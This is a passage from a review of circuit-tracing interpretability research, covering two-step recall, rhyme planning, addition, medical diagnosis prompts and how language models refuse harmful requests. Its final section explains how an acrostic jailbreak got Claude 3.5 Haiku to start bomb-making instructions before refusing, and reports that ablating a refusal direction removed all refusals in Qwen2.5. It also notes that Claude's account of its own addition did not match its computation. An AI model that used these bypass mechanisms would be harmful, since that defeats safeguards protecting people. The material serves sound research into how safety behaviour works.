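Jacopin used random features and altered models as controls. His intervention worked at only one position in the prompt, almost always the last token. In 25 of 30 trials, a random feature also had its greatest effect on its own favoured word at the last token, so the position mostly showed where any feature has the most influence on the next word, rather than where the model chooses its rhyme. The size of the effect was more specific to the real features. In the two strongest cases, they raised the target word's probability to 48% and 85%, whereas no random feature raised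 its own word above 0.3%. In a third case, the real feature reached 0.9% and the best random one 0.2%, so Jacopin did not count the effect as specific to the feature. The effect disappeared when he ran the procedure on a version of Gemma with random weights and on one with its trained weights shuffled.

### Tests on known mechanisms

Researchers can also check the method on a mechanism they already largely understand. The interpretability company Goodfire did this in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, which tests how GPT-2 small completes a span of years. After "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should choose a number above 11. Michael Hanna and two colleagues had found in 2023 that certain MLP neurons promote later years and suppress earlier ones. Dunefsky and colleagues had also studied this circuit, using per-layer transcoders.

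Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features, built a graph for the 1711 prompt, and examined how its most influential features behaved with other starting years. Many promoted larger numbers, so the graph showed relevant parts of the mechanism without the long series of experiments that the earlier work had needed. But one of the most influential features promoted ending years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another affected the answer only when the war began in 1711. A third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires, and others promoted even numbers or multiples of five.

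Some of these differences may come from the test. Goodfire chose its features from one prompt, while the earlier researchers combined results from many. Goodfire also measured each feature's direct effect on the answer in isolation and reported no interventions, so it is unclear whether the odd features matter to GPT-2 or only to the transcoder.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) instead created a known difference by editing one fact in a model in each of 20 trials, then building graphs with a CLT trained before the edit. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3, while the completeness score fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about related, unedited facts. The CLT's errors therefore increased where the model had changed, and the replacement score was more sensitive to the increase. This doesn't show that a graph can recover the new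 mechanism. Neither score would detect the problem in a case like Olah's, where the transcoder produces the right output by steps the model doesn't take, because there would be no error to measure.

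## Two-step recall, rhyme planning and addition

Some of the clearest results from circuit tracing come from short prompts whose answer depends on something the prompt doesn't mention. For the Dallas prompt, this is Texas. For a rhyming poem, it can be a word the model hasn't written yet, and for a sum, it is partial information about the total.

### From Dallas to Austin

In the graph that Lindsey and colleagues drew for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for "Dallas" activate a group of Texas features. Features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capital cities in general. Both groups activate "say Austin", which raises the logit for "Austin". A shortcut edge also runs from "Dallas" to "say Austin" without passing through the Texas features.

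The researchers then suppressed each group in Claude 3.5 Haiku by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activity. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital". Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left the Texas features largely unchanged. Some of these effects follow from the same arithmetic that produced the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues give more weight to changes in the model's answer. Suppressing "Dallas" made the model name the capitals of other states, and suppressing "say a capital" made it give completions that were not capitals. In each case the model lost one of the two pieces of information it needed but still used the other.

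The researchers tested the middle step more directly by swapping its features. They traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph, with California features where the Texas features had been. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than suppression alone, because many kinds of damage could make "Austin" less likely. To produce "Sacramento", later parts of the model had to use the California features to find the matching capital.

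Lindsey and colleagues made similar swaps with other places. When the new place was not a US state, it took a stronger injection to change the answer. The researchers suggest that features for such places fit less naturally into the mechanism active on this prompt, which is plausible because the prompt asks about a state. The swaps between states are still more convincing evidence, because weaker injections were enough to change the answer.

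These experiments establish that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents Texas on this prompt and that the representation affects the answer. The model may not need it, though, because the shortcut from "Dallas" also promotes "Austin", and the swap doesn't measure how much each route contributed to the original answer. One prompt also can't show how the model answers other questions of this form. The model might have no shortcut for a small town that is seldom mentioned alongside its state capital, and might rely mostly on the shortcut for a very common pairing.

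### The same question in open models

Arora and colleagues repeated the case study with neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version of Meta's model trained for conversation. The 23 neurons they picked by hand fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They call the match with the groups in Claude striking because both the model and the units were different. However, they chose neurons that had meaningful descriptions, and already knew which groups the earlier study had found. Some labels are also imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un".

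The interventions are stronger evidence than the labels. Changing the activity of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name another state's capital. Changing the "state" group did not change the top answer, although the tracing method had scored its neurons highly. The model may have other ways of representing that the question is about a state, or the method may have overestimated the neurons' importance.

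Arora and colleagues also tested one "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions about different cities. By varying its activity between zero and twice the normal level, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases, for example from "Austin" to "Texas" for Dallas. The question never names the state, so the model must have retrieved it. This fits a model that finds the state first and then converts it into a capital, but it would also fit one that associates Dallas with both words and falls back on "Texas" when something blocks "Austin".

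Patel and colleagues tested the middle step more broadly by asking Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about capitals. Half involve a US state and half involve another country, such as the one containing Munich. Their labelling software found a group of features for the right state or country in nearly every graph. Setting the group's activity to zero or doubling it shifted the probability of the correct answer as expected. These changes are milder than the negative multiples used on Claude, so they are less likely to produce an artificial effect.

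The pattern held whether Gemma had answered a question correctly or not. So when the model got a capital wrong, it had often retrieved the right state or country, but this had too little influence on the final answer. But a higher probability for the correct capital doesn't necessarily make it the top answer.

Together with Birardi and Paulo's successful swaps between states, these results make it likely that a causally active middle step is common on questions of this type. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* also notes that such circuits in Gemma 2 2B look similar to those in Claude, a far larger model. Neither replication rules out a direct route from city to capital. Both used questions about capitals, so they provide little evidence about harder combinations, such as the questions with a year as the middle term that models in Yang, Kassner and colleagues' study mostly got wrong.

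### A rhyme chosen in advance

On the Dallas prompt, the hidden step helps produce the next word. Lindsey and colleagues also looked for a hidden step that affects a word several tokens later. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers traced back from "rabbit" and found an important part of the circuit at the line break, which is a token of its own, before the second line began. Features active on "it" activated features for rhymes with that sound, which then activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later promoted the word itself. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line without a particular ending in view and finding a rhyme at the last word.

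*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* sets two requirements for planning. A model's internal representation of a future word must cause it to produce that word later (forward planning) and to write earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). Finding the representation isn't enough to show either. For example, a model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from saying "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" next either way, so this would be forward planning without backward planning.

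Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both kinds in Claude. They traced the word "like" in the middle of the second line and found that the "rabbit" features had promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a transition suited to "habit" instead, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". So the planned word influenced the structure of the line as well as its ending.

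They also suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature from another poem, testing one token at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. This fits the graph, but the position alone is weak evidence because Jacopin's random features also tended to work best at the prompt's last token. The changes in wording are more specific evidence.

In a broader test, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Some of the new lines led naturally to the word, such as "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Others did little to set it up, such as "who tried to be helpful and green", which followed a first line about a bot named Claude. One published example for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word.

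Injecting a word shows that the model can use a plan it is given, but not how often it forms one by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the transcoder missed the features or the model didn't plan.

### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot prompt to Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They counted an autoencoder feature as evidence of planning if it met two conditions. It had to promote a later word directly, and suppressing it had to remove that word and change both the next word and at least one word in between. No feature met both conditions at any point in the line. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last word, where cues about sound combined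 with cues about compulsion from "had to grab", so Gemma seems to have improvised the ending.

The same model did plan in some programming tasks. When it wrote code to sort a list of pairs by their second element, it wrote a comma partly because a feature already represented the "1" that would later select that element. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma switched between planning and improvising, even from one token to the next. That a model doesn't plan one couplet is therefore poor evidence that it can't plan at all.

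Larger models carry information about the rhyme at the line break, but most don't appear to use it there. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained simple classifiers to predict the coming rhyme from a model's internal activity. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, the classifiers worked much better at the line break than at the first word of the new line. They then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. This produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples from Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

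Those two models kept relying on the last word of the first line. Gemma relied on that word in its early layers but on the line break from around layer 30. Replacing the outputs of five attention heads with those from the other poem produced most of the same effect. The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of prompts and has an uncertainty range of 48% to 78%, but the contrast with the other two models is large.

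In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested rhyme planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they calculated the average difference in internal activity between first lines with one ending and first lines with the other. They then added this difference to the model's activity at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all the models, although less reliably in the weakest ones. Adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, and the result for Gemma 3 27B agrees with Ma and Rui's.

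Changing the activity at the last word doesn't by itself demonstrate a plan, because it may only change which sound the model has to match. The model could still look back at that sound when it reaches the end of the next line. Maar and colleagues therefore also tested the words in between. They removed the first line and the final rhyming word, then asked the model to complete what was left. All the models supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words already favoured that rhyme. When the researchers steered a poem towards a new rhyme, its wording came to favour the new rhyme about as strongly. For instance, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

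*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found much less backward planning in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. In the larger models, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme in about 40% of poems, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. This steering also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. But when the original words were put back and the steering was left on, the model was about as likely to end with the new rhyme as it was with the changed words.

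The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and looked for any preference for the rhyme in the remaining words. A short phrase at the very end, such as "in the night", could create that preference. The Qwen study compared two versions of a line while still pushing the model towards the new rhyme, so a small advantage from the wording would be harder to see. Its rule for finding rhyme features also missed many of them. In the largest Qwen models, the study did find some features for specific words, such as "night", that helped to set up short phrases like "in the night".

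Qwen-3 did better at planning one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it can write "accountant". Models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually chose correctly. Its graph contained planning features for "accountant" that activated "say an" features. Switching off the planning features made "an" less likely. In cases that models had got wrong, multiplying the planning features' activity by five made "an" much more likely, while boosting random features did not. The effect became much weaker when the researchers held all the other features fixed, which suggests that the "accountant" features act largely through intermediate features.

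The findings in Claude 3.5 Haiku are therefore unusual because its plan affects a whole line and consists of particular words, whereas the studies of open models mostly dealt with rhyme sounds. Claude may plan further ahead than the open models tested so far, but part of the difference could come from the methods.

### Adding 36 and 59

The Dallas graph has two steps in sequence with a shortcut beside them, whereas most of the important structure in the addition graph is parallel. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. Some features on the two numbers represent the exact number, some the last digit and others the approximate size. One path then computes the last digit of the sum, while others estimate its size with low or moderate precision.

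On the low-precision path, a feature for adding a number near 57 contributes to one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. On the last-digit path, a feature for numbers ending in 9 leads to one for adding such a number. That leads to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which activates one for sums ending in 5. The final features combine the results of both paths to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

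Ameisen and colleagues call a feature such as "6 plus 9" a lookup-table feature, because it stores one entry of the addition table that children learn by heart. They also explain why the model needs this extra step. Before its threshold, a feature's reading is a sum of separate contributions from its inputs. If $h(a,b)$ is the reading for the sum $a+b$, then

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4),$$

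because both sides contain the same four contributions. Suppose a feature is meant to detect that the total is 5. It has to exceed its threshold for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, but then at least one reading on the right must exceed the threshold as well. The feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose totals are 4 and 6. A single step therefore can't detect a total in general, and the model needs features for narrower combinations first.

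To test the graph, the researchers reversed the activity of each group of features. Reversing the last-digit features of either number suppressed the whole last-digit path but left the estimate of about 92 mostly intact. Reversing the features for approximate size did the opposite. This supports the claim that the paths are largely separate. When the researchers suppressed the "6 plus 9" features, the model's predictions spread over about five numbers, as one would expect if it still had a rough estimate of the total but had lost the exact last digit.

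The specific wrong answers were harder to explain. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the final 6 in 36, the model confidently answered 98. It seemed to have added the remaining 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 in 59 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into the 98. Both wrong answers kept the right tens digit and lost the right last digit, so the failed prediction doesn't count against separate paths. But the graph evidently doesn't explain what the model does when the feature for one of the digits is suppressed.

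One sum could be a special case, so the researchers also examined connections among features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums they had used to check their labels. They found the same kinds of features connected in the same general order, and almost no features represented the complete answer before the last few layers. This agrees with earlier studies in which models added numbers by combining several rough rules.

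When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it described a different method: adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. They traced the answer "95" in that conversation too and found the same features as in the short prompt. Their explanation is that a model learns to describe addition from explanations in its training data but learns to add by a separate process, which doesn't teach it to describe its own method.

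The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in text that contains no written sum, such as a list of citations to the journal *Polymer*, where volume 36 appeared in 1995. The feature responds because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ends in 9, so the year of publication ends in 5. When the researchers replaced it with a "9 plus 9" feature, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, this time matching the last digit of 9 + 9 = 18. Suppressing the "6 plus 9" feature had only a weak direct effect on the prediction, but it weakened later features for the sum enough to change the year.

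A sum can also be a middle step, as Texas is in the Dallas prompt. The model completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, so it has to work out 9 without giving it as the answer. In the graph for this prompt, the features for 4 + 5 promote "9" as an answer, as they would in a simple sum. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, help direct the result into the multiplication.

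## Medical diagnosis prompts

The hidden step in the Dallas prompt is a US state. Lindsey and colleagues also looked for hidden steps in medical prompts, where the step would be a diagnosis. A doctor may want to know how a language model reached a suggestion, but the model's written explanation may not describe the computation that produced it.

### A disease the prompt doesn't name

The main prompt describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant. She has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and a blood test shows mildly raised liver enzymes. The model has to choose one other symptom to ask her about. Claude 3.5 Haiku's most likely answer was "visual disturbances", followed by "proteinuria" (protein in the urine).

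Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. The word "preeclampsia" doesn't appear in the prompt, but several features related to it were active. Some respond most strongly to the word itself, some to discussions of the condition's symptoms, and others to any text about the condition. The researchers grouped them all together.

In the graph, features for the patient's pregnancy, pain, headache, blood pressure and liver results activate the preeclampsia group. Pregnancy is the strongest input, followed by blood pressure, and the other findings contribute much less. The preeclampsia group then activates features for further signs of the disease, which promote the two answers. The model also activates features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which can cause similar pain and abnormal liver tests.

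These weights make medical sense, because preeclampsia occurs only during pregnancy or soon after it, and high blood pressure is its main sign. The second answer, "proteinuria", is also a sign of the disease, but it fits the question less well because the question asks what the patient is experiencing, and she can't feel protein in her urine. The model may have been recalling signs of preeclampsia largely without accounting for which of them she could report.

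To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the group of preeclampsia features in the original model. The features for the disease's other symptoms switched off, and the most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. So the preeclampsia features affected the answer, and the new answer fits the rival diagnosis already in the graph.

The result is still less specific than the swap from Texas to California. Loss of appetite accompanies many illnesses, so it points to the gallbladder less clearly than yellowing skin would. The suppressed group also included features for discussions of preeclampsia's symptoms, so suppressing it may have directly removed information about vision problems as well as the diagnosis. A stricter test would replace the preeclampsia features with those of a third disease and check whether the model's output changed to a symptom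 of that disease. Lindsey and colleagues don't report such a swap for any medical prompt.

### Three more patients

Lindsey and colleagues also published graphs for three similar prompts, without reporting interventions on them.

One prompt describes a 35-year-old woman whose severe headache began at the gym and feels different from her usual ones. The model suggested asking about neck stiffness. Headache features activated features for sudden, severe headaches and for subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain, and these promoted the word "neck". The haemorrhage features also helped activate a group of features for symptoms of meningitis, an infection around the brain, although meningitis was not a particularly likely diagnosis here. Evidence of a bleed isn't evidence of an infection, so this connection looks more like an association between two conditions that share symptoms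 than a step in a diagnosis.

Another patient, aged 24, has a severe headache, confusion, a fever, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and recently lived in a college dormitory. The model suggested asking about a rash. Features for neck stiffness activated meningitis features, which promoted "rash". The model's written explanation was that a rash would help distinguish meningitis from other possible causes, but the connections the researchers describe link the rash only to meningitis.

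The last patient is a 45-year-old man who has become tired and short of breath over a month, and whose ankles swell by evening. The model suggested asking about chest pain. Its graph contains features for heart failure and for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart that includes heart attacks. Both groups promote "chest", as do more general features for heart symptoms. The heart failure features receive input from the swollen ankles and shortness of breath. But the acute coronary syndrome features receive only weak input from any of the symptoms, so the graph doesn't explain why the model considered that diagnosis.

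Asking about chest pain is a good way to distinguish acute coronary syndrome, which typically causes it, from heart failure, which usually doesn't. A doctor might ask for that reason, or because a heart attack needs immediate treatment even if it is the less likely diagnosis. The model, however, might simply associate heart problems with chest pain. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses or whether the danger of a heart attack influenced its answer.

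An edge shows that a feature promotes an answer, which could happen in all three cases. Changing the patient described in the prompt might help to separate them. If the two leading diagnoses both caused chest pain, a model that chose questions to distinguish between diagnoses should ask about something else, whereas a model relying on association would probably still ask about chest pain.

### Does the model reason like a doctor?

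Lindsey and colleagues describe the preeclampsia graph as "a process that mirrors clinical diagnostic thinking". In a differential diagnosis, a doctor lists the possible causes of a patient's symptoms and uses questions and tests to rule some out. The preeclampsia graph contains a list of causes, but there is little evidence that the model chose its question to rule any of them out. It could have used a simpler rule: find the most likely disease and name a sign of it that the prompt doesn't mention. This rule would also explain why the model asked about a symptom of gallbladder disease when preeclampsia was suppressed.

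The cases were also easy. Lindsey and colleagues say the patients had textbook symptoms that pointed to a clear candidate diagnosis, whereas real patients' symptoms are often much more ambiguous. They grouped the features by hand, and they note many other medical features were active, some of them less relevant to the diagnosis. They think the model generally uses many rough rules in parallel, some more clinically sound than others.

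In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) treat the preeclampsia case as an example of the kind of structure that understanding requires. They begin with a doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis of an unusual case. The model's past accuracy isn't enough to go on, because she can't know which past cases are similar enough without already knowing the disease. So they argue that she needs to know something about the process inside the model.

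In their account, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if "sound circuitry" produces its answer. Circuitry is sound if its features and connections match real relationships in the subject and would reliably give correct answers if they controlled the output. If the model were merely repeating medical phrases, they argue, the edges should run straight from the words of the prompt to "visual disturbances". Instead, the edges pass through preeclampsia, much as a doctor's reasoning would.

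The graph covers a single answer, leaves part of the computation in error terms, and combines several features under the name "preeclampsia". Queloz and Beckmann therefore conclude that it supports only "local" trust, in this type of diagnosis for this type of case. They contrast the graph with a mechanism that other researchers found in Llama 3.1 8B, where the same 28 neurons help with ordinary sums and with questions such as which month comes six months after August. A mechanism that works across many problems gives more reason to trust the model on new ones.

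Results from one prompt don't establish that the model would use the same route for another patient with preeclampsia, especially one with less typical symptoms. Finding an indirect route also doesn't rule out a direct one, since the graph for the Dallas prompt had both.

Queloz and Beckmann expect models to use several routes at once, and argue that finding a rough rule among them doesn't prove a lack of understanding. They give the example of Claude adding 36 and 59, where a rough estimate is only one part of the method. But researchers know what each route contributes to a sum and can check this against thousands of cases, whereas no one has shown that the rough rules used for the medical prompts correct one another's mistakes.

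### Tracing models trained on medical data

Circuit-tracing studies of medical models are scarce. Tan, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models*, compared graphs of Gemma-2-2B before and after training only its MLP layers on about 24,000 medical questions and cases. With the original model's transcoders, the replacement model almost never predicted the same next token as the retrained model, so researchers can't assume that public transcoders will work on a specialised version of a model.

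Tan and colleagues solved this by training the existing transcoders further, which took 0.2 hours on one H100 chip. They compare this with 210 hours for training from scratch, over a thousand times as long. But the 210 hours are Ameisen and colleagues' estimate for a much larger cross-layer transcoder, so the difference for a comparable transcoder is probably smaller.

Their main example is a patient with fever, weight loss and thrush, a yeast infection. The correct answer was HIV. In the original model, the symptoms connected directly to HIV, which Tan and colleagues call pattern matching. But a longer path from fever to flu, then to pneumococcal infection and tuberculosis, had more influence, and the model answered incorrectly. This path is also medically wrong, because pneumococcal bacteria don't cause tuberculosis. After the medical training, the model answered correctly, and a new path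 ran from viruses and other pathogens to opportunistic infections, which take advantage of a weak immune system, then to immune deficiency and HIV.

In another example, the original model correctly diagnosed diabetes, mainly through direct connections from the symptoms. Its direct connections also pointed to the right disease in the HIV example, but its longer chain led it toward a wrong one. A diagnosis in the middle of a graph is therefore not enough to show good reasoning, and someone with medical knowledge also has to check whether each step is true.

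The study provides only limited evidence that medical training improves a model's reasoning in general. Tan and colleagues identified correct and incorrect reasoning features by hand in ten samples and reported no interventions to confirm the paths. On a test of uncommon medical cases, the training raised accuracy only from 50.79% to 52.27%, so the striking change in the HIV example is unlikely to be typical.

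Other researchers have begun to trace why medical models change their answers when someone rewords a question. *PSF-Med* (2026) measured how often this happens in six models that answer questions about chest X-rays. The rate ranged from 8.1% to 58.2%, depending on the model and the set of images. Google's MedGemma-4B changed its answer in 15.6% of cases on one set and 42.4% on the other.

*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) connects some of these changes to a feature at layer 17 of MedGemma-4B. The feature responds differently to questions about whether a finding is present and questions about whether it can be excluded. In one example, patching this feature reversed 28% of the change in the model's preference between "yes" and "no", compared with 8% for control features. The paper presents this as a case study and describes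 other features as likely to matter too.

*MedGemma Circuit Tools*, from SAIL Lab at the University of New Haven, adds transcoders for layers 17 and 29 so that researchers can test whether the wording feature influences a later feature that helps determine the model's "yes" or "no" answer. The lab still calls this two-step circuit a candidate. The transcoders cover only two layers and were trained only on text, so they can't produce a full graph of how the model interprets an X-ray.

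### What a graph can tell a clinician

A doctor can use a graph to see which findings most influenced an answer and which other diagnoses the model represented. The graph can also help the doctor check the model's written explanation. In the preeclampsia case, the explanation included the disease, and the intervention confirmed that the model had used it in choosing the answer. In the chest pain case, according to the explanation, the symptom would raise suspicion of a more urgent heart condition, but the graph didn't show whether this had influenced the choice. These checks don't show whether the answer is right. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they warn against trusting medical answers without a human expert.

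A graph would be more useful than a list of active medical features, because those features may have little to do with the answer. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave three open models 60 descriptions of patients and asked how urgently each needed care. The models answered either in their own words or by choosing a letter from A to D. When patients were described in everyday language, the smaller Gemma 3 model was 16.7 percentage points more accurate in its own words than when choosing a letter, but the larger one was 10 points less accurate.

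The identified medical features were active on the patient's description in both formats, but inactive at the position where the model chose a letter. At that position, in both Gemma models, more than 91% of the absolute direct influence on the letters came from features that were most active on the multiple-choice instructions. However, this calculation doesn't show whether attention had carried medical information from the description into those features. An attribution graph could help answer that by tracing their inputs back to the patient's symptoms.

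Finding that a model represents a danger also doesn't guarantee that researchers can make it act on that information. In Basu, Patel and colleagues' *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), Qwen 2.5 7B recognised only 65 of 144 hazardous cases in its answers. Simple classifiers trained on its internal activity scored 0.982 at separating hazardous from harmless cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But increasing the activity of 20 features associated with hazards corrected none of the 79 cases the model had missed. Adding a vector computed from the model's correct and missed cases corrected 19 of the 79 but made 4 correct answers wrong.

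The gap between what the model represented internally and what its answers showed may be smaller than those figures suggest. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that could only tell these two sources apart would score about 0.83. The feature experiment was also a weak test, because Basu and colleagues trained their autoencoder on only about 63,000 tokens. It had an average of 1,455 features active at once, about six times as many as the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Changing random features had no effect either, so the intervention may have been too weak to change any answer.

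## Refusals and a jailbreak

The model Basu and colleagues studied could represent a medical hazard internally without identifying it in its answer. But when a model refuses a harmful request, its representation of the danger affects what it writes. Lindsey and colleagues traced how this happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also traced a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

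### From a danger to a refusal

The researchers asked Claude to write an advertisement for cleaning with two household products that produce a toxic gas when mixed. Claude will advertise either product by itself, so to refuse this request it has to connect the combination with the danger. Its refusals usually start with "I apologize", so the researchers traced back from the word "I".

In the graph, features for the two products activate a group of features for the dangers of mixing them. This group activates features for harmful requests in general, which activate features for an assistant refusing, and these promote the word "I". Features for a conversation between a person and an assistant also support the refusal. The conversation and refusal features suppress a group for an assistant warning a user. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that safety training made the standard refusal so strong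 that it prevents a warning the model might otherwise have given.

They tested this by suppressing three of the groups in turn. Without the features for the dangers of mixing, the refusal features switched off and the model wrote the advertisement, although it added a warning after it had mentioned both products. Without the harmful-request features, it wrote something more like a public safety notice. Without the conversation features, it began with a warning. So the model can represent the danger without refusing. Each answer fit the part of the graph that the researchers had suppressed.

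### Several dozen refusal features

To see how general this pattern is, Lindsey and colleagues estimated connection strengths between features across many prompts. Features for assassination, criminals and blackmail were among those that promote a general harmful-request feature. The researchers then built graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and ranked the features by their average influence. Several dozen strongly interconnected features were consistently influential when the model refused.

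The features fell into two main categories. Features for particular dangers, such as back doors in computer security, respond mostly to ordinary text. Features for harmful requests respond to many kinds of danger, typically when a user asks an assistant for something harmful. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about separate dangers during pretraining, its first and longest stage of training, and that later training connects them to a general idea of a harmful request.

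Their evidence is that transcoders trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features. But that text contains few refusals, so the transcoders were unlikely to learn features for them even if the model had. Comparing the connections in one model before and after safety training would be a better test. Some ability to refuse also seems to develop before safety training. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that models that had only been through pretraining refused 15–48% of harmful requests, and that circuits with under 1% of the parameters refused all of them. These circuits are parts of the network, not graphs of features, and their refusal rate is informative only if they still answer harmless requests.

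In the survey, the decoder vectors of Claude's refusal features fell loosely into several groups, which suggests that refusal depends on a more complicated mechanism than one yes-or-no switch. Yet in two open models, *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) found a direction that works much like a switch. Removing it from Qwen2.5 3B's residual stream reduced refusals of harmful requests from 84.3% to zero. Adding a direction found in the same way raised refusals of harmless requests from 1.8% to 99.5%. Results for the 7B model were similar.

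These findings would be compatible even if they came from the same model. If many features write partly along the same direction, removing that direction can block all of them at once. The effect of removing it therefore shows that refusal can depend on a single direction, but not how the model decides that a request is harmful. An attribution graph is more useful for that question.

### A harmful word hidden in initials

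When someone asks Claude directly how to make a bomb, the graph for its refusal resembles the one for the cleaning products prompt. Features for "bomb" and "make" together activate features for making a bomb. These activate features for requests about dangerous weapons, and then the general harmful-request and refusal features.

The jailbreak hides the word "bomb" in the initials of other words. Claude wrote out the hidden word, gave one sentence of partial instructions, and then said it could not provide details. Lindsey and colleagues built graphs for several points in this reply.

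The first graph shows how Claude wrote the word. Separate groups of features used the initials to promote answers containing particular letters or pairs of letters. Their effects added up at the output to favour "BOMB", but the graph contained no feature that combined the letters into the idea of a bomb. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model did not represent the word's meaning until it had written the word. A graph can miss features, so this absence isn't proof, but the model had about a 10% chance of getting the end of the word wrong, as one might expect if no representation of the whole word guided the letters. Two features related to harmful requests were active just before the reply, but only at about 2% of their strength on the direct request.

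Once Claude had written "BOMB", it could process the word like any other token. Features for bombs and explosives became active, but Claude still began to give instructions. In the graphs for this part of the reply, features for requests for instructions promoted the opening, and simple copying and grammar accounted for most of the next few words. The researchers found no strong path towards a refusal. Two features that might have led to one were active on "BOMB", at about 30% and 10% of their strength on the direct request.

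### Activating the missing feature

In the direct request, features for *making* a bomb led to the refusal. In the jailbreak, these features were inactive on the word "BOMB" and became active only after Claude had written "To make a bomb". Lindsey and colleagues therefore suspected that Claude had represented the bomb and the request for instructions separately.

To test this, they activated one of the "make a bomb" features on the word "BOMB", at ten times the strength it reached later in the reply. The harmful-request features became active, the probability of "I" as the next word rose to 85%, and the model refused immediately. They then tried strengthening features for bombs in general. At the strengths they tried, refusal never became the most likely response, and its probability never exceeded 6%.

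Ten times the normal strength is a large change, but the comparison makes the result more convincing. If any strong signal about bombs could cause a refusal, the general bomb features should have caused one too. The experiment supports the idea that the refusal was delayed because the model hadn't combined the two pieces of information, but it doesn't show why. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that attention didn't bring them together. Their intervention caused a refusal only when they let attention patterns change, so the graph, which holds attention fixed, leaves out part of the mechanism.

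### Why the refusal came at a new sentence

By the time Claude had written "To make a bomb", the features for making a bomb were about 80% as active as they were when the request was made directly. A refusal had become possible, with a probability of about 5%. Slight changes to the jailbreak's wording could make a refusal at this point highly likely.

As the sentence went on, the model became almost certain to continue it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a conflict between the pressure to finish a grammatical sentence and the tendency to refuse. The next-word probabilities fit this account, but they are weaker evidence than an intervention, because a model that tended to complete familiar lists would behave in much the same way.

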